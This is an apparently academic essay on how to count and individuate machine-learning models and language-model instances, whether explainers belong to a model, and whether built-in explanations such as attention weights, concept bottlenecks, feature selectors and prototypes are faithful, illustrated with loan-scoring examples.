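Files and running copies are easy to count, but an explanation may be about something else. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, holds that machine-learning systems are abstract mathematical objects, linked to the computers that run them but distinct from them. One reason is that a running copy can malfunction. If a faulty memory chip turns two late payments into 130 and the bank refuses the applicant, an accurate account of the function *f* will not explain the refusal. Ordinarily nothing malfunctions, and running a copy is simply the easiest way to find out what *f* does.

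Copies of large language models are harder to count. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the things associated with a language model would have a mind, if any does. Their candidates are also useful for counting copies. The "model" is the abstract function given by an architecture and its weights, and a "physical instance" is a piece of hardware running it. Physical instances don't correspond one-to-one with conversations, because a provider may compute successive parts of one conversation on servers in different places, and a single chip works on several conversations at once. A "virtual instance" is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.

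Even a virtual instance can be too small a unit, because some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through a conversation. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that what users talk to is bound to the thread of the conversation and its memory. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance even then, partly because of the rich internal information a model carries forward from one word to the next. After such a switch, a request to explain "the model's" answer in the tenth message may concern different weights from the same request about the second.

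In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue that much of the writing about language models assumes some answer to when two models are the same, but has no framework for counting them. They propose four levels of analysis, based on an analogy with software and on social epistemology, the study of how groups and institutions come to know things. Beckmann and Butlin report that, for Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. On this account, the three agree with Glukhov that "how many?" has no answer until somebody says what they are counting, but they are more optimistic about finding a small set of levels to choose from.

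Ferrario goes further and argues that AI systems, though not the trained models inside them, have proper identity criteria. The account starts with a system's purpose, such as predicting credit risk from financial data. It adds a "trustworthiness profile", a list of commitments the system has to meet, and a number τ that measures how well it meets them. Two systems with the same purpose are identical at a given time if they have the same profile and the same value of τ. In a toy version where accuracy is the only commitment, τ is 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is between 70 and 90, and 0 below that.

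In one of Ferrario's examples, two parcel-sorting machines use different neural networks but keep the same commitments equally well, so Ferrario considers them identical as sorting robots. The warehouse's managers find this hard to accept because the machines differ so much in design and maintenance costs. "Interchangeable" might be a better word than "identical". In another example, two hospitals buy copies of one tool for finding bone fractures and deploy them on the same day. One hospital retrains its copy carefully and the other does not, and once their performance diverges, the copies are no longer the same system.

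The account has trouble with repairs. A fitness app develops a fault, its τ falls, and engineers replace its model and restore τ to the old value under the same commitments. By the formula, the repaired app is identical to the app before the fault, because the profile and τ are the same at both times. Yet Ferrario concludes that the original app did not persist, and compares it to a watch that, on this view, becomes a new watch when somebody takes it apart and reassembles it. That conclusion follows only if identity also requires that τ never drop in between. Ferrario mentions a continuous path between the two times, but the formula compares only the endpoints.

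A criterion of this kind is also too coarse for explaining decisions. Two loan scorers could both be 92 per cent accurate but make their mistakes on different people. The toy version would count them as the same model, even though one refuses an applicant whom the other approves, and a reason for that refusal can hardly be true of both.

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, compare behaviour in more detail. In their credit-scoring example, a lender trains a second model on the same records with different settings, and retrains the original on records from a local branch. They treat both results as copies and grade each as "justifiably", "equally", "weakly" or "almost" trustworthy, depending on how many outputs it preserves and how similar they are. They first define the grades for a single description of an applicant, such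 as a divorced woman of 27, so a copy could do well for one group and badly for another. These grades would tell a lender more than a single accuracy figure about whether explanations of the original model still apply to the copy.

### What an explainer can tell apart

An explainer that only submits applications and reads the scores cannot distinguish two networks with the same function. In symbols, if $f_1(x) = f_2(x)$ for every *x*, then

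$$E(f_1, x) = E(f_2, x)$$

as long as *E* uses the same settings, reference data and random choices both times. LIME and SHAP, in the forms that query only the scorer, work this way. As Buijsman observes, most technical explanation methods are about how the output depends on the input, and for that question the function is all that matters.

A very small example shows what such methods miss. Let *d* be an applicant's debt minus the average debt, and suppose two networks both compute a risk equal to *d*:

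$$A:\ y = d \qquad\qquad B:\ y = \max(0, d) - \max(0, -d)$$

If *d* is 3, both return 3, and if *d* is −3, both return −3. But network B has one unit that is active only for above-average debt and another that is active only for below-average debt, and network A has neither. LIME and SHAP would give the same explanation for both networks, but a researcher who looked at the hidden units would describe the two networks differently.

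An explainer that uses the weights cannot always distinguish the two networks. Input gradients are computed from the weights, but here the gradient is 1 for both networks wherever *d* is not zero. Using the weights therefore does not guarantee that an explainer depends on more than the function.

Some differences that a weight-reading method can detect are worth ignoring. For example, "Unit 7 responds to heavy debt" may be true of the bank's original network but false of the reordered one, where the same unit is number 3. Only the numbering has changed, so a good explanation would describe the unit by what it computes. Networks A and B, however, differ in how they arrive at the score.

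Faithfulness concerns the process behind a prediction, so it needs a criterion for sameness that is finer than the function and coarser than the parameters. A and B compute the same function but work differently, while reordering changes the parameters but not the process. Such a criterion would roughly define when two algorithms are the same, and Blass and colleagues found no all-purpose definition of that. The purpose of an explanation usually narrows the choice of criterion. An applicant who wants to know which change would have reversed a refusal needs only the function. A researcher who wants to know whether training produced a detector for above-average debt has to compare internal steps, and should say which differences between them count.

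### Does adding an explainer make a new model?

Developers can train a side branch together with its predictor by minimizing a combined error:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + k\,L_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures errors in the scores, $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures errors in the reasons, and *k* sets how much the reasons matter. Let θ be one of the weights in the shared layers. A training step moves it against the slope of *L*, by an amount that depends on the step size η:

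$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial \theta} + k\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{exp}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Suppose θ is 0.50, η is 0.1, *k* is 0.5, and the two slopes are 0.2 and −0.6. Training on the scores alone would lower θ to 0.48. Joint training raises it to 0.51, because the errors in the reasons push θ up by more than the errors in the scores push it down. Over thousands of steps, the shared layers will normally end up with different weights, and the predictor will give at least some applicants different scores, even though the finished score never depends on the reason.

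The comparison here is with the predictor that $L_{\text{pred}}$ alone would have produced from the same starting weights and the same order of examples, which may never have been trained. Those conditions matter because networks trained on the same task can differ substantially inside while performing about equally well, as Morcos and colleagues show in work that Glukhov cites. If a bank trained one scorer with a branch and another without, from different random starting weights, it could not attribute every difference between them to the branch.

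The alternative is to finish training the scorer first, freeze its weights, and then train only the branch. The predictor then keeps the same function, the same algorithm under any definition, and the same parameters, as it does with a probe whose errors never reach the network. But freezing has to cover everything the score uses. Some networks contain layers that keep running averages of the data passing through them, and if those averages keep updating while the branch trains, the scores can change even though every weight stays fixed.

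Counting products can reverse both answers. If the bank promises its customers explanations when it adds the frozen branch, that promise is a new commitment in Ferrario's sense, so the system is new even though its predictor is unchanged. If the bank instead retrains an existing scorer jointly with a branch, and the commitments and τ stay the same, it has the same system with different weights. Laws on modified models set their own criteria.

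Someone who relies on the scores needs to keep track of the predictor. After the bank adds a frozen branch, its earlier accuracy measurements and explanations of individual scores still hold. After joint training, the bank has to measure accuracy again, and an explanation of a score from the old predictor may be false of the new one, even for an applicant who gets the same score from both.

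## Is the explaining part a part of the model?

A bank can add an explainer to its loan scorer without changing a single score, so checking the predictor doesn't tell the bank whether the explainer has become part of its model. People use different criteria to decide, usually without saying which. They might ask whether the two parts are packaged together, whether developers trained them together, what the explainer is made of, or whether the score depends on it. The answers to these questions differ when the explainer is a side branch of the predictor.

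### Inside the package or outside it

The simplest test is whether the explainer comes with the model. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide for newcomers, comes close to this test when it describes intrinsic explanations as "part of the model or part of the model output".

However, what sellers call a model is a poor guide to where its boundaries lie. Sun and colleagues observe that companies often sell a trained network together with safety filters and standing instructions, and call the whole bundle a model. They think bundling doesn't change what a product consists of technically. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still calls its document for Gemini 3 Pro a "model card", although it covers product-level safety filters.

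Philosophers of mind similarly disagree about whether a person's mind can include things outside the head. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that location should not decide the matter. Under their parity principle, a process outside the head is cognitive if we would readily call it cognitive were it inside. A notebook could therefore be part of the memory of someone who depends on it. Applied to models, the principle would make an explainer on another server part of the model if we would count it as part were it stored in the model's own file.

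This principle sensibly implies that moving a side branch to another computer doesn't change whether it is part of the model. But it doesn't settle whether the branch is part of the model. Someone could equally argue that a branch on a separate server is obviously a separate program, so it must remain separate after an engineer moves it into the file. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* raises the same difficulty for Clark and Chalmers. One could equally adopt an internalist parity principle, and choosing between that and theirs requires deciding beforehand whether the mind extends.

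Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that being coupled to a thing is different from being part of it. A pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician, and the nerve cells leading to a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for extended minds makes this mistake. Whoever is right about minds, the distinction is useful for machine learning. LIME may send a scorer thousands of altered applications to explain one refusal, but that doesn't make LIME part of the scorer.

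For Adams and Aizawa, whether a process is cognitive depends on the nature of the process itself. They therefore need a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no well-established one. Sun and colleagues have proposed a definition that could serve the same purpose for AI models.

### What training produced

Sun and colleagues define an AI model as "trained parameters and their architecture". They use "architecture" to mean the exact layout of operations that turns inputs into outputs, not a general family of designs. An AI system also includes an interface and the configuration that connects everything.

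They drew three criteria from a 2024 description by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Something belongs to the model if it is a core component that the system uses to make inferences, its parameters change during the building phase, and those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduced the criteria to two, requiring only that it be a component of the system and consist of trained parameters. Architecture doesn't meet the second criterion, but they included it because parameters can't compute anything without it. They applied the criteria to the elements of a large language model and its surroundings.

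| Element | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Training sets them |
| Architecture | Yes | The weights are unusable without it |
| User's prompt | No | It is an input |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | No | It is an input too, with no trained parameters |
| Activations (intermediate numbers computed for one input) | No | They are passing results of a calculation |
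| Temperature (a setting that affects which words come out) | No | It has no parameters and can change after deployment |
| Database that the system searches for documents | No | It holds data and belongs to the system |
| Input and output filters | Sometimes | Only some filters have trained parameters |
| Adapters (small sets of weights trained on top of a frozen model) | Yes | They are trained, and work only with the model's own weights |

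The definition is already somewhat hard to apply to filters. The table allows a trained filter to be part of the model, but Sun and colleagues treat output filters as components of the system when they discuss regulation. They also limit the definition to neural networks, with language models mainly in mind, and concede that people could call their boundaries arbitrary. Applying the definition to a loan scorer extends it beyond its main purpose.

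Under this definition, activations are not part of the model. In a bottleneck, the ratings *e* are activations, since the program computes them afresh for each applicant, so they are excluded, although the network *q* that computes them is part of the model. The terms $w_i x_i$ in a readable model are excluded for the same reason. An individual explanation is therefore never part of the model by this definition, so the useful question is whether the explainer is.

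A side branch consists of trained parameters and is a component of the bank's product, so it belongs to some model. Whether that is the same model as the predictor depends on another of Sun and colleagues' rules, which says that several trained parts make up one model if they work together to produce a single inference and can't produce it on their own. The branch can't work without the shared layers, but the predictor works without the branch. It's also unclear whether a score and a reason are one inference or two, and so whether the bank has a single model or two models that share their early layers. Sun and colleagues' examples don't help, because an adapter, unlike a side branch, changes the main output.

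A surrogate fitted anew for each query is even harder to classify. LIME fits its formula at one input, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) notes, so if the bank refuses 300 applicants a day, LIME fits 300 formulas a day. The program that does the fitting has no trained parameters, so it is outside the model. But the weights in each formula come from minimizing an error, as trained parameters do, and last for only one applicant, as activations do. They do not stay fixed after deployment, as the original version required, but Sun and colleagues dropped that requirement from the shorter version. We could also call each formula a model of its own, in which case the bank produces 300 new models every day. The exact Shapley calculation is easier to place because it only averages differences between scores and fits nothing, so it is outside the model.

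The definition doesn't require developers to train all the parts together, since they can train an adapter long after the original model. This seems right. *Explainable Deep Learning* gives a good reason to care about joint training, since a network can learn to output explanations that do well on some measure of fidelity. But that is a reason to hope for good explanations, not a reason to count the explaining part as part of the model. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between explaining something by its past causes and by its components. Training history belongs with the past causes. Suppose one bank trains a branch jointly with its scorer, another trains a branch on a frozen scorer, and by coincidence their files are identical. It would be strange to say that the branch is part of the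 model at only one of the banks.

### Removing the explainer

Another way to tell whether something is part of a model is to remove it and see whether the output changes. Clark and Chalmers apply this test to external aids, arguing that if we remove one, the person's "behavioural competence will drop". *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of language-model interpretability, similarly defines intrinsic methods as those in which the model generates the explanation during the prediction and relies on it.

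Removing an attached explainer or a side branch leaves every score the same. Removing the ratings from a bottleneck leaves the scoring part with no input, so the program stops. To learn anything more, a tester has to put something neutral in their place, such as the average rating. Suppose a bottleneck rates debt (*d*) and repayment trouble (*r*) from 0 to 10, computes

$$y = 80 - 5d - 3r$$

and refuses anyone who scores below 50. An applicant with *d* = 6 and *r* = 2 scores 44. If the tester replaces the debt rating with an average of 4, the score rises to 54 and the applicant passes, so the debt rating made the difference.

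The removal test can miss a part that matters when another part can do the same job. Craver and colleagues give the example of kidneys. If a surgeon removes one of a person's two kidneys, the other takes over, so the concentration of the blood stays much the same even though both kidneys had been regulating it. A loan scorer can have backups too. If a bank refuses everyone with *d* above 5 or *r* above 5, it will still refuse an applicant with 8 on both when the tester neutralizes only one rating. The tester would have to neutralize both at once, or try applicants with only one bad rating.

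An engineer could also easily cheat the deletion test by making the product withhold the score until the attached explainer returns a reason. Deleting the explainer would then stop the score from appearing, even though the content of the reason has no effect on the score. A tester can expose this by keeping the explainer and changing the reason it returns.

### Between the application and the score

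Philosophers of scientific explanation have developed a stricter test along these lines. Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that biologists identify the components of a mechanism by "mutual manipulability". In Krickel's summary in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, a part of the whole counts as a component if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part.

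Baumgartner and Casini (2025) describe Craver's account as widely received, but in 2017 they had argued that it was incoherent. A part belongs to the whole, so anyone who changes the whole's activity has already changed some of its parts, and this can't be an experiment on how one affects the other. Craver and colleagues reply by replacing "the whole" with its input and its output. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To find out whether a certain sensory neuron is part of the mechanism, researchers can do three experiments:

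- disable the neuron, touch the head, and see whether the worm fails to reverse;
- stimulate the neuron directly and see whether the worm reverses;
- touch the head and see whether the neuron fires as the worm reverses.

The neuron's activity must be of the same kind, and within an overlapping range, in all the experiments. Otherwise researchers might find that a touch makes the neuron fire weakly and that very strong artificial stimulation has some effect, and wrongly combine the two findings. If all the results are positive, the neuron lies causally between the touch and the reversal.

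The debt rating in the bottleneck passes this test, with the application as input and the score as output. Neutralizing the rating raised the score from 44 to 54, and setting it to 8 by hand, with the application unchanged, lowers the score to 34. When the tester submits an application with heavier debts, the rating rises from 6 to 8 and the score again falls to 34. Suppose instead that a side branch prints the same two ratings for the same applicant. Its debt rating also rises with heavier debts, but changing the printed 6 to an 8 leaves the score at 44, so the branch fails the test. The product that withholds its score also fails, because rewording the reason it gives doesn't change the score.

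Craver and colleagues argue that passing the test is sufficient for being a component but not necessary. Their example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal axle turns. Nobody can ride without it, but pedalling doesn't change it, and nobody can drive the bicycle forward by adjusting it. A loan scorer's weights are similar. A new application changes the activations but not the weights, so activations can pass the test while weights fail it. Sun and colleagues' table instead puts weights inside the model and activations outside.

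The two approaches don't really contradict each other. Sun and colleagues list the lasting components that somebody builds, whereas Craver and colleagues ask what happens between an input and an output. A score depends on both the weights and the activations.

The test is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that the side branch plays no part in the score. But an engineer can read the program and confirm that no route leads from the branch to the score. Craver and colleagues accept this kind of structural evidence, such as the fact that two neurons don't connect.

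### Narrow interfaces

Herbert Simon and John Haugeland drew boundaries by how strongly things interact. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Haugeland defined a component as a fairly self-contained portion of a system that interacts with other components only through interfaces. He described an interface as a point of contact where interactions are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple" (quoted in Aizawa, *Haugeland on Systems*).

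LIME and the scorer have a clear interface, since LIME sends altered applications and gets scores back. The interface between the two halves of the bottleneck is just as clear, because only two ratings pass through it. A side branch, however, reads the shared internal numbers, and there may be hundreds of these with no agreed meaning. By this test, the bottleneck is easier to split than the side branch is to detach, even though only the bottleneck's explanation determines the score. A narrow interface lets an engineer replace part of a program without disturbing the rest, but a part can have one whether or not it affects the output.

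Parts may also not need to interact to count as one system. Aizawa points out that most muscles have no interface with one another, yet a standard anatomy textbook treats them as a single muscular system. Similarly, a random forest consists of many separately grown decision trees that vote on the answer. The trees never interact, but most people call the forest one model.

The table shows the test results for the four wirings. For the bottleneck and the readable model, "changing the explanation" means changing the ratings or terms that the program uses, since changing a printed copy would have no effect.

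| Test | Attached explainer | Side branch | Bottleneck | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it come in the same package? | If the seller chooses | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Did developers train it with the predictor? | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Does it consist of trained parameters? | Shapley no, LIME unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does changing the explanation change the score? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
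| Does a narrow interface separate it from the rest? | Yes | Usually not | Yes | No |

### The repackaging argument

The one-file product from the start shows that packaging alone can't make an explanation more faithful. The argument is general and has four steps.

1. Bundle any predictor *f* and any attached explainer *E* into one function, as the firm did:

$$M(x) = (f(x),\ E(f, x))$$

2. Suppose that whatever comes in the package is part of the model. Then *E* is part of *M*.
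3. Suppose also that an explanation is built-in if part of the model produces it. Then the reasons from *E* are built-in.
4. These steps work for any *f* and any *E*, so anyone can turn any post hoc explanation into a built-in one by defining *M*.

This includes worthless explainers. *E* could print "income too low" after every refusal, regardless of how the scorer worked, and *M* would still be a valid function.

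We can also do the reverse and describe a concept bottleneck as two models in sequence, a rating model *q* and a scoring model *p*. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* comes close to this when it calls the second half of a concept bottleneck a "classic transparent model". Someone who takes "post hoc" to mean "produced by a separate model" could then call the ratings post hoc.

Neither description changes any step in the calculation of *y*, so the same explanation is equally faithful under both. Gao and colleagues consider post hoc methods fundamentally limited because these methods rely on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's native computation. If we put LIME inside *M*, its approximations become part of *M*'s native computation, but they approximate *f* exactly as well as before.

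The argument applies only to redescribing a system. Joint training changes more than the description, so it may make the explanations more or less faithful. Some division between built-in and post hoc explanations may still matter for faithfulness, but it can't depend only on whether the explaining part is packaged with the model.

### A causal criterion, a purpose, or neither

One reply is to apply Gao and colleagues' test and call an explanation built-in only if it is on the causal path to the output. Neither redescription changes that path, so LIME is still post hoc and the bottleneck's ratings are still built-in. The side branch is post hoc with respect to the score.

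The causal criterion has to consider how much of the score depends on the explanation, not just whether any of it does. Suppose an engineer changes the bundled product so that the score drops by a thousandth of a point whenever the printed reason mentions debt. The reason now affects the score, but only slightly. This is more than redescription, because the scores change, but it shouldn't make anyone trust the reasons more. In a strict bottleneck, by contrast, the application can affect the score only through the ratings.

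The criterion also does not establish that an explanation is accurate. The counterfactual about the bank's decision tree was true although it had no effect on the refusal, and a rating labelled "debt" could drive the score while measuring something else. An explanation on the causal route helped produce the score, so it is not a rationalization, but experiments are needed to tell whether its label is correct.

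Madsen and colleagues suggest that working on only one specific model is another sign that a method is intrinsic. Bundling LIME with a predictor wouldn't affect this sign either, because LIME would still work on other predictors. But an engineer could write a list of excuses for a single loan scorer, and those would be no more intrinsic than excuses that suited every scorer.

Another reply is that the boundary depends on what we want to know. Craver and colleagues hold that mechanisms belong to the things a worm does, not to the worm itself. On this view, *E* is outside the mechanism that computes the score but inside the one that produces a refusal letter with a reason in it. The firm that sells *M* can truthfully say that *E* helps to produce the output if "output" means the whole letter. Sun and colleagues also treat their boundary as a tool. They use it to assign responsibilities, and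 would revise or abandon it if it stopped matching real differences in control.

If purpose sets the model's boundary, sellers may choose whichever purpose flatters their product. Broad purposes also let in too much. Krickel notes that leg movements satisfy mutual manipulability when the task is to find the exit of a maze, although hardly anyone would conclude that legs are part of spatial memory. Similarly, if the purpose is to produce the refusal letter, the office printer counts as part of the model. When the dispute is about an explanation, though, the explanandum determines which purpose is relevant. An applicant who asks why the score was 44 is asking about the steps from the application to the score, which do not involve *E*. If a customer asks why the letter mentions debt, the relevant steps continue past the score and include *E*. The appeal to purpose therefore specifies the output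 in question, which the causal criterion does not do.

The last option is to stop dividing explanations into built-in and post hoc. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the inside of neural networks, does this only in part. It sorts methods first by what they explain, such as weights or single neurons, because how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to engineers than whether they use it during or after training. But it keeps the built-in/post hoc division at a lower level. Oh judges explanations by whether they are true within limits that their users openly acknowledge, which requires no decision about where the model ends.

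Dropping the division between built-in and post hoc *models* would lose little. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes, researchers can often apply post hoc methods to intrinsically interpretable models too, so the same bottleneck can have both ratings that determine its score and a LIME explanation that does not. The causal distinction between *explanations* is worth keeping under some name, because a loan officer who thinks the debt rating is wrong needs to know whether correcting it would change the applicant's score. The correction would change the score if the model uses the bottleneck, but only the letter if the rating comes from the side branch.

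## Does building an explanation in make it true?

A bottleneck's debt rating helps produce the score, but the model's structure doesn't guarantee that the rating measures debt. Designers of built-in explanations often go beyond claiming a causal role and say that their explanations are faithful by construction. Researchers have found gaps in that claim for most of the well-known designs.

### Attention weights

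Many networks that process text contain attention layers, which weight the words of a text before combining them. In the networks that researchers argued about in 2019, one such layer came just before the output:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

An earlier part of the network, the encoder, computes a list of numbers $h_t$ for each word. The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and θ and σ turn the weighted sum of the $h_t$ into a prediction. Since the prediction depends on the weights, people often read a heavily weighted word as a reason for the prediction.

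In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) changed the attention weights in a network that had classed a film review as negative. The network had given the review a score of 0.01, with a heavy weight on the word "waste". A very different set of weights, with "was" prominent, left the score at 0.01. They also ranked words by attention and by gradient, another measure of importance, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On a large set of film reviews, the average τ was only 0.37.

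The encoder seems to be largely responsible. It read each text in both directions, so its numbers for "was" also held information about the surrounding words. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that handles each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews, and from about 0.1 to 0.65 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. The attention layer was equally easy to inspect in both networks, but its weights were a better guide when each one applied to numbers that described only a single word.

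In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights by hand, one text at a time. No trained network had produced the altered weights, so they were not an alternative explanation of anything a network had done. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks with all the attention weights fixed at equal values. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task was a poor test of attention. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

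They then trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while weighting words differently. On film reviews, one copy scored 0.905 against the original's 0.902, although its attention weights were very different. To test the copy's attention weights, they passed them to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. That network scored 0.905 with the original's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the copy's.

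Ordinary training therefore tends to put weight on words that matter for the task. But the copy had the same architecture and predicted just as well, even though its weights were a poor guide to which words mattered, so the architecture doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as "an" explanation, not "the" explanation.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention matched other measures of importance, and still found that showing it to people did not increase their trust and reliance. That result concerns usefulness, not faithfulness. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, says the debate is unlikely to end soon. By 2025, researchers were treating attention as something that itself needs explaining. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable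 circuits*, note that a leading method for tracing computations in commercial language models does not fully explain their attention patterns.

### Weights that a network computes for each case

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from a readable weighted sum and made it more flexible:

$$y = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

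The $h_i$ are concepts computed from the input, and a neural network computes new weights $\theta_i$ for every input. The explanation lists the concepts with their weights, and the products of the two add up exactly to the output. This exactness guarantees very little, because if one concept always equals 1, the network can set its weight to the output of any black box and all the other weights to zero.

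They therefore added a training penalty that pushes the weights to behave like real slopes. Suppose the only concept is debt, *d*, and the network has learned the weight θ = *d*, so that the risk is *y* = *d*². For an applicant with *d* = 3, the explanation is "debt 3, weight 3, risk 9". A reader would expect one more unit of debt to add 3 to the risk, but it adds 7. The slope at *d* = 3 is 6, and the penalty grows with the gap between this slope and the weight of 3. The penalty makes accurate explanations more likely, but training trades it off against predictive accuracy. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a network that outputs the parameters of a linear formula for each case can encode the answer in them.

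An explanation from a side branch has less support, because it doesn't even add up to the score. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, proposed systems that give an explanation with each decision and a confidence level for both, and stressed that the explanation must actually be related to the decision. Sharing layers does not ensure this. If the shared layers produce 100 numbers, the score might use the first 50 and the explanation the last 50. The two outputs would probably still correlate because both describe the same applicant, so a correlation would not show that they had a common basis.

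### Concepts that leak

A concept bottleneck can still hide what drives a prediction, though it looks safer because people label the concepts in the training data and the network learns to match the labels. The network usually passes on a soft score, such as 0.81 for "high debt", and the exact value can carry information unrelated to debt. Suppose a group of applicants all have high debt and half of them default. The true label is the same for everyone, so it cannot separate the defaulters from the rest. If the network learns to output 0.81 for likely defaulters and 0.89 for the others, a loan officer sees two similar debt ratings, but the scoring part of the model can use the difference to predict who will default.

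Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

This is the uncertainty about the outcome *y* that remains once we know the yes-or-no concepts *c*, minus what remains when we also know the soft scores $\hat c$. If the two scores in the example separated the defaulters perfectly, the first term would be one bit and the second zero, so one bit would have leaked.

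*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits the discovery to two papers from 2021, by Margeloiu and colleagues and by Mahinpei and colleagues. In one demonstration, the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones with only two concepts active. Suppose the concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4" and all ten digits were equally common. A program given only the true concept labels would classify those two digits correctly but have to guess on the other eight, for an accuracy of 60 per cent. Soft scores allow higher accuracy because a 9 and a 0 resemble a 4 to different degrees.

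Rounding the scores to yes or no does not always prevent leakage, since *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that it can occur without soft scores too. Ordinary tests also miss it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) presents pairs of models with similar evaluation scores but different amounts of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak and that leakage does not directly affect performance. It tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the predicted concepts give better results, they must contain extra information.

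Newer designs have not solved the problem. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage as the share of the information about the outcome that a predicted concept contains, minus the share that the true concept contains. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied a measure of this kind to one training run of each of four designs. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, a version that represents each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. An energy-based design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so little information leaks through them.

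### Selectors that signal the answer

In another design, a selector network processes the whole input and picks out a few features, such as pixels or words, and a second network classifies the input from those alone. The selected features serve as the explanation. Since the classifier never receives the rest of the input, it seems that nothing else could have affected the classification.

Jethani and colleagues found a loophole in which the selector's choice of features can itself convey the label. Suppose a selector passes on only "income" for applicants who should be approved and only "age of oldest account" for those who should be refused. The classifier can then ignore the values and predict the label from which feature it receives. The researchers proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as there are labels, the best solution under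 the usual training objective selects at most one feature per input.

Their experiment used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. To detect a code, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with pixels hidden at random. It learns what the visible pixels indicate but cannot learn a particular selector's code. L2X and INVASE are earlier selectors, and REAL-X is their own fix.

| Selector | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
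|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected one pixel per image. The pixel itself revealed almost nothing about the digit, which a guess would get right about 10 per cent of the time. This selection was the smallest that kept accuracy within 5 per cent of a network that received every pixel, which made the result starker. REAL-X prevents the choice of pixels from encoding the prediction by training the classifier on random selections. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, with 1 as the best rank. REAL-X averaged 1.08 and L2X averaged 3.57.

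Selectors can also leave out a feature that matters in every case. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan may best predict a patient's risk of dying; if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can select the more useful image each time without selecting troponin. On three artificial datasets with a similar switching feature, L2X selected that feature in 24, 31 and 62 per cent of cases, while REAL-X selected it in every case.

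### Prototypes

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, classifies a picture of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. Chen and colleagues argued that its reasoning is transparent and human-like, according to *This Reads Like That* (2023). The network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors. It then compares every vector with every prototype, keeps the best match for each prototype, and classifies the picture from the resulting similarity scores, as *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) describes. Training also replaces each prototype with a vector from a training picture, so there is always a patch of that picture to show the user.

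The scores are easy to follow, but they compare vectors, not pictures. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) shows a "misleading" prototype, where the network matched two patches by texture although people might expect them to be dissimilar. *This actually looks like that* (2024) argues that the displayed patch does not correspond to the area the network used. If a network reduces a picture 224 pixels wide to a 7 × 7 grid, each vector lines up with a square 32 pixels wide, but earlier layers may have mixed in information from a much larger area.

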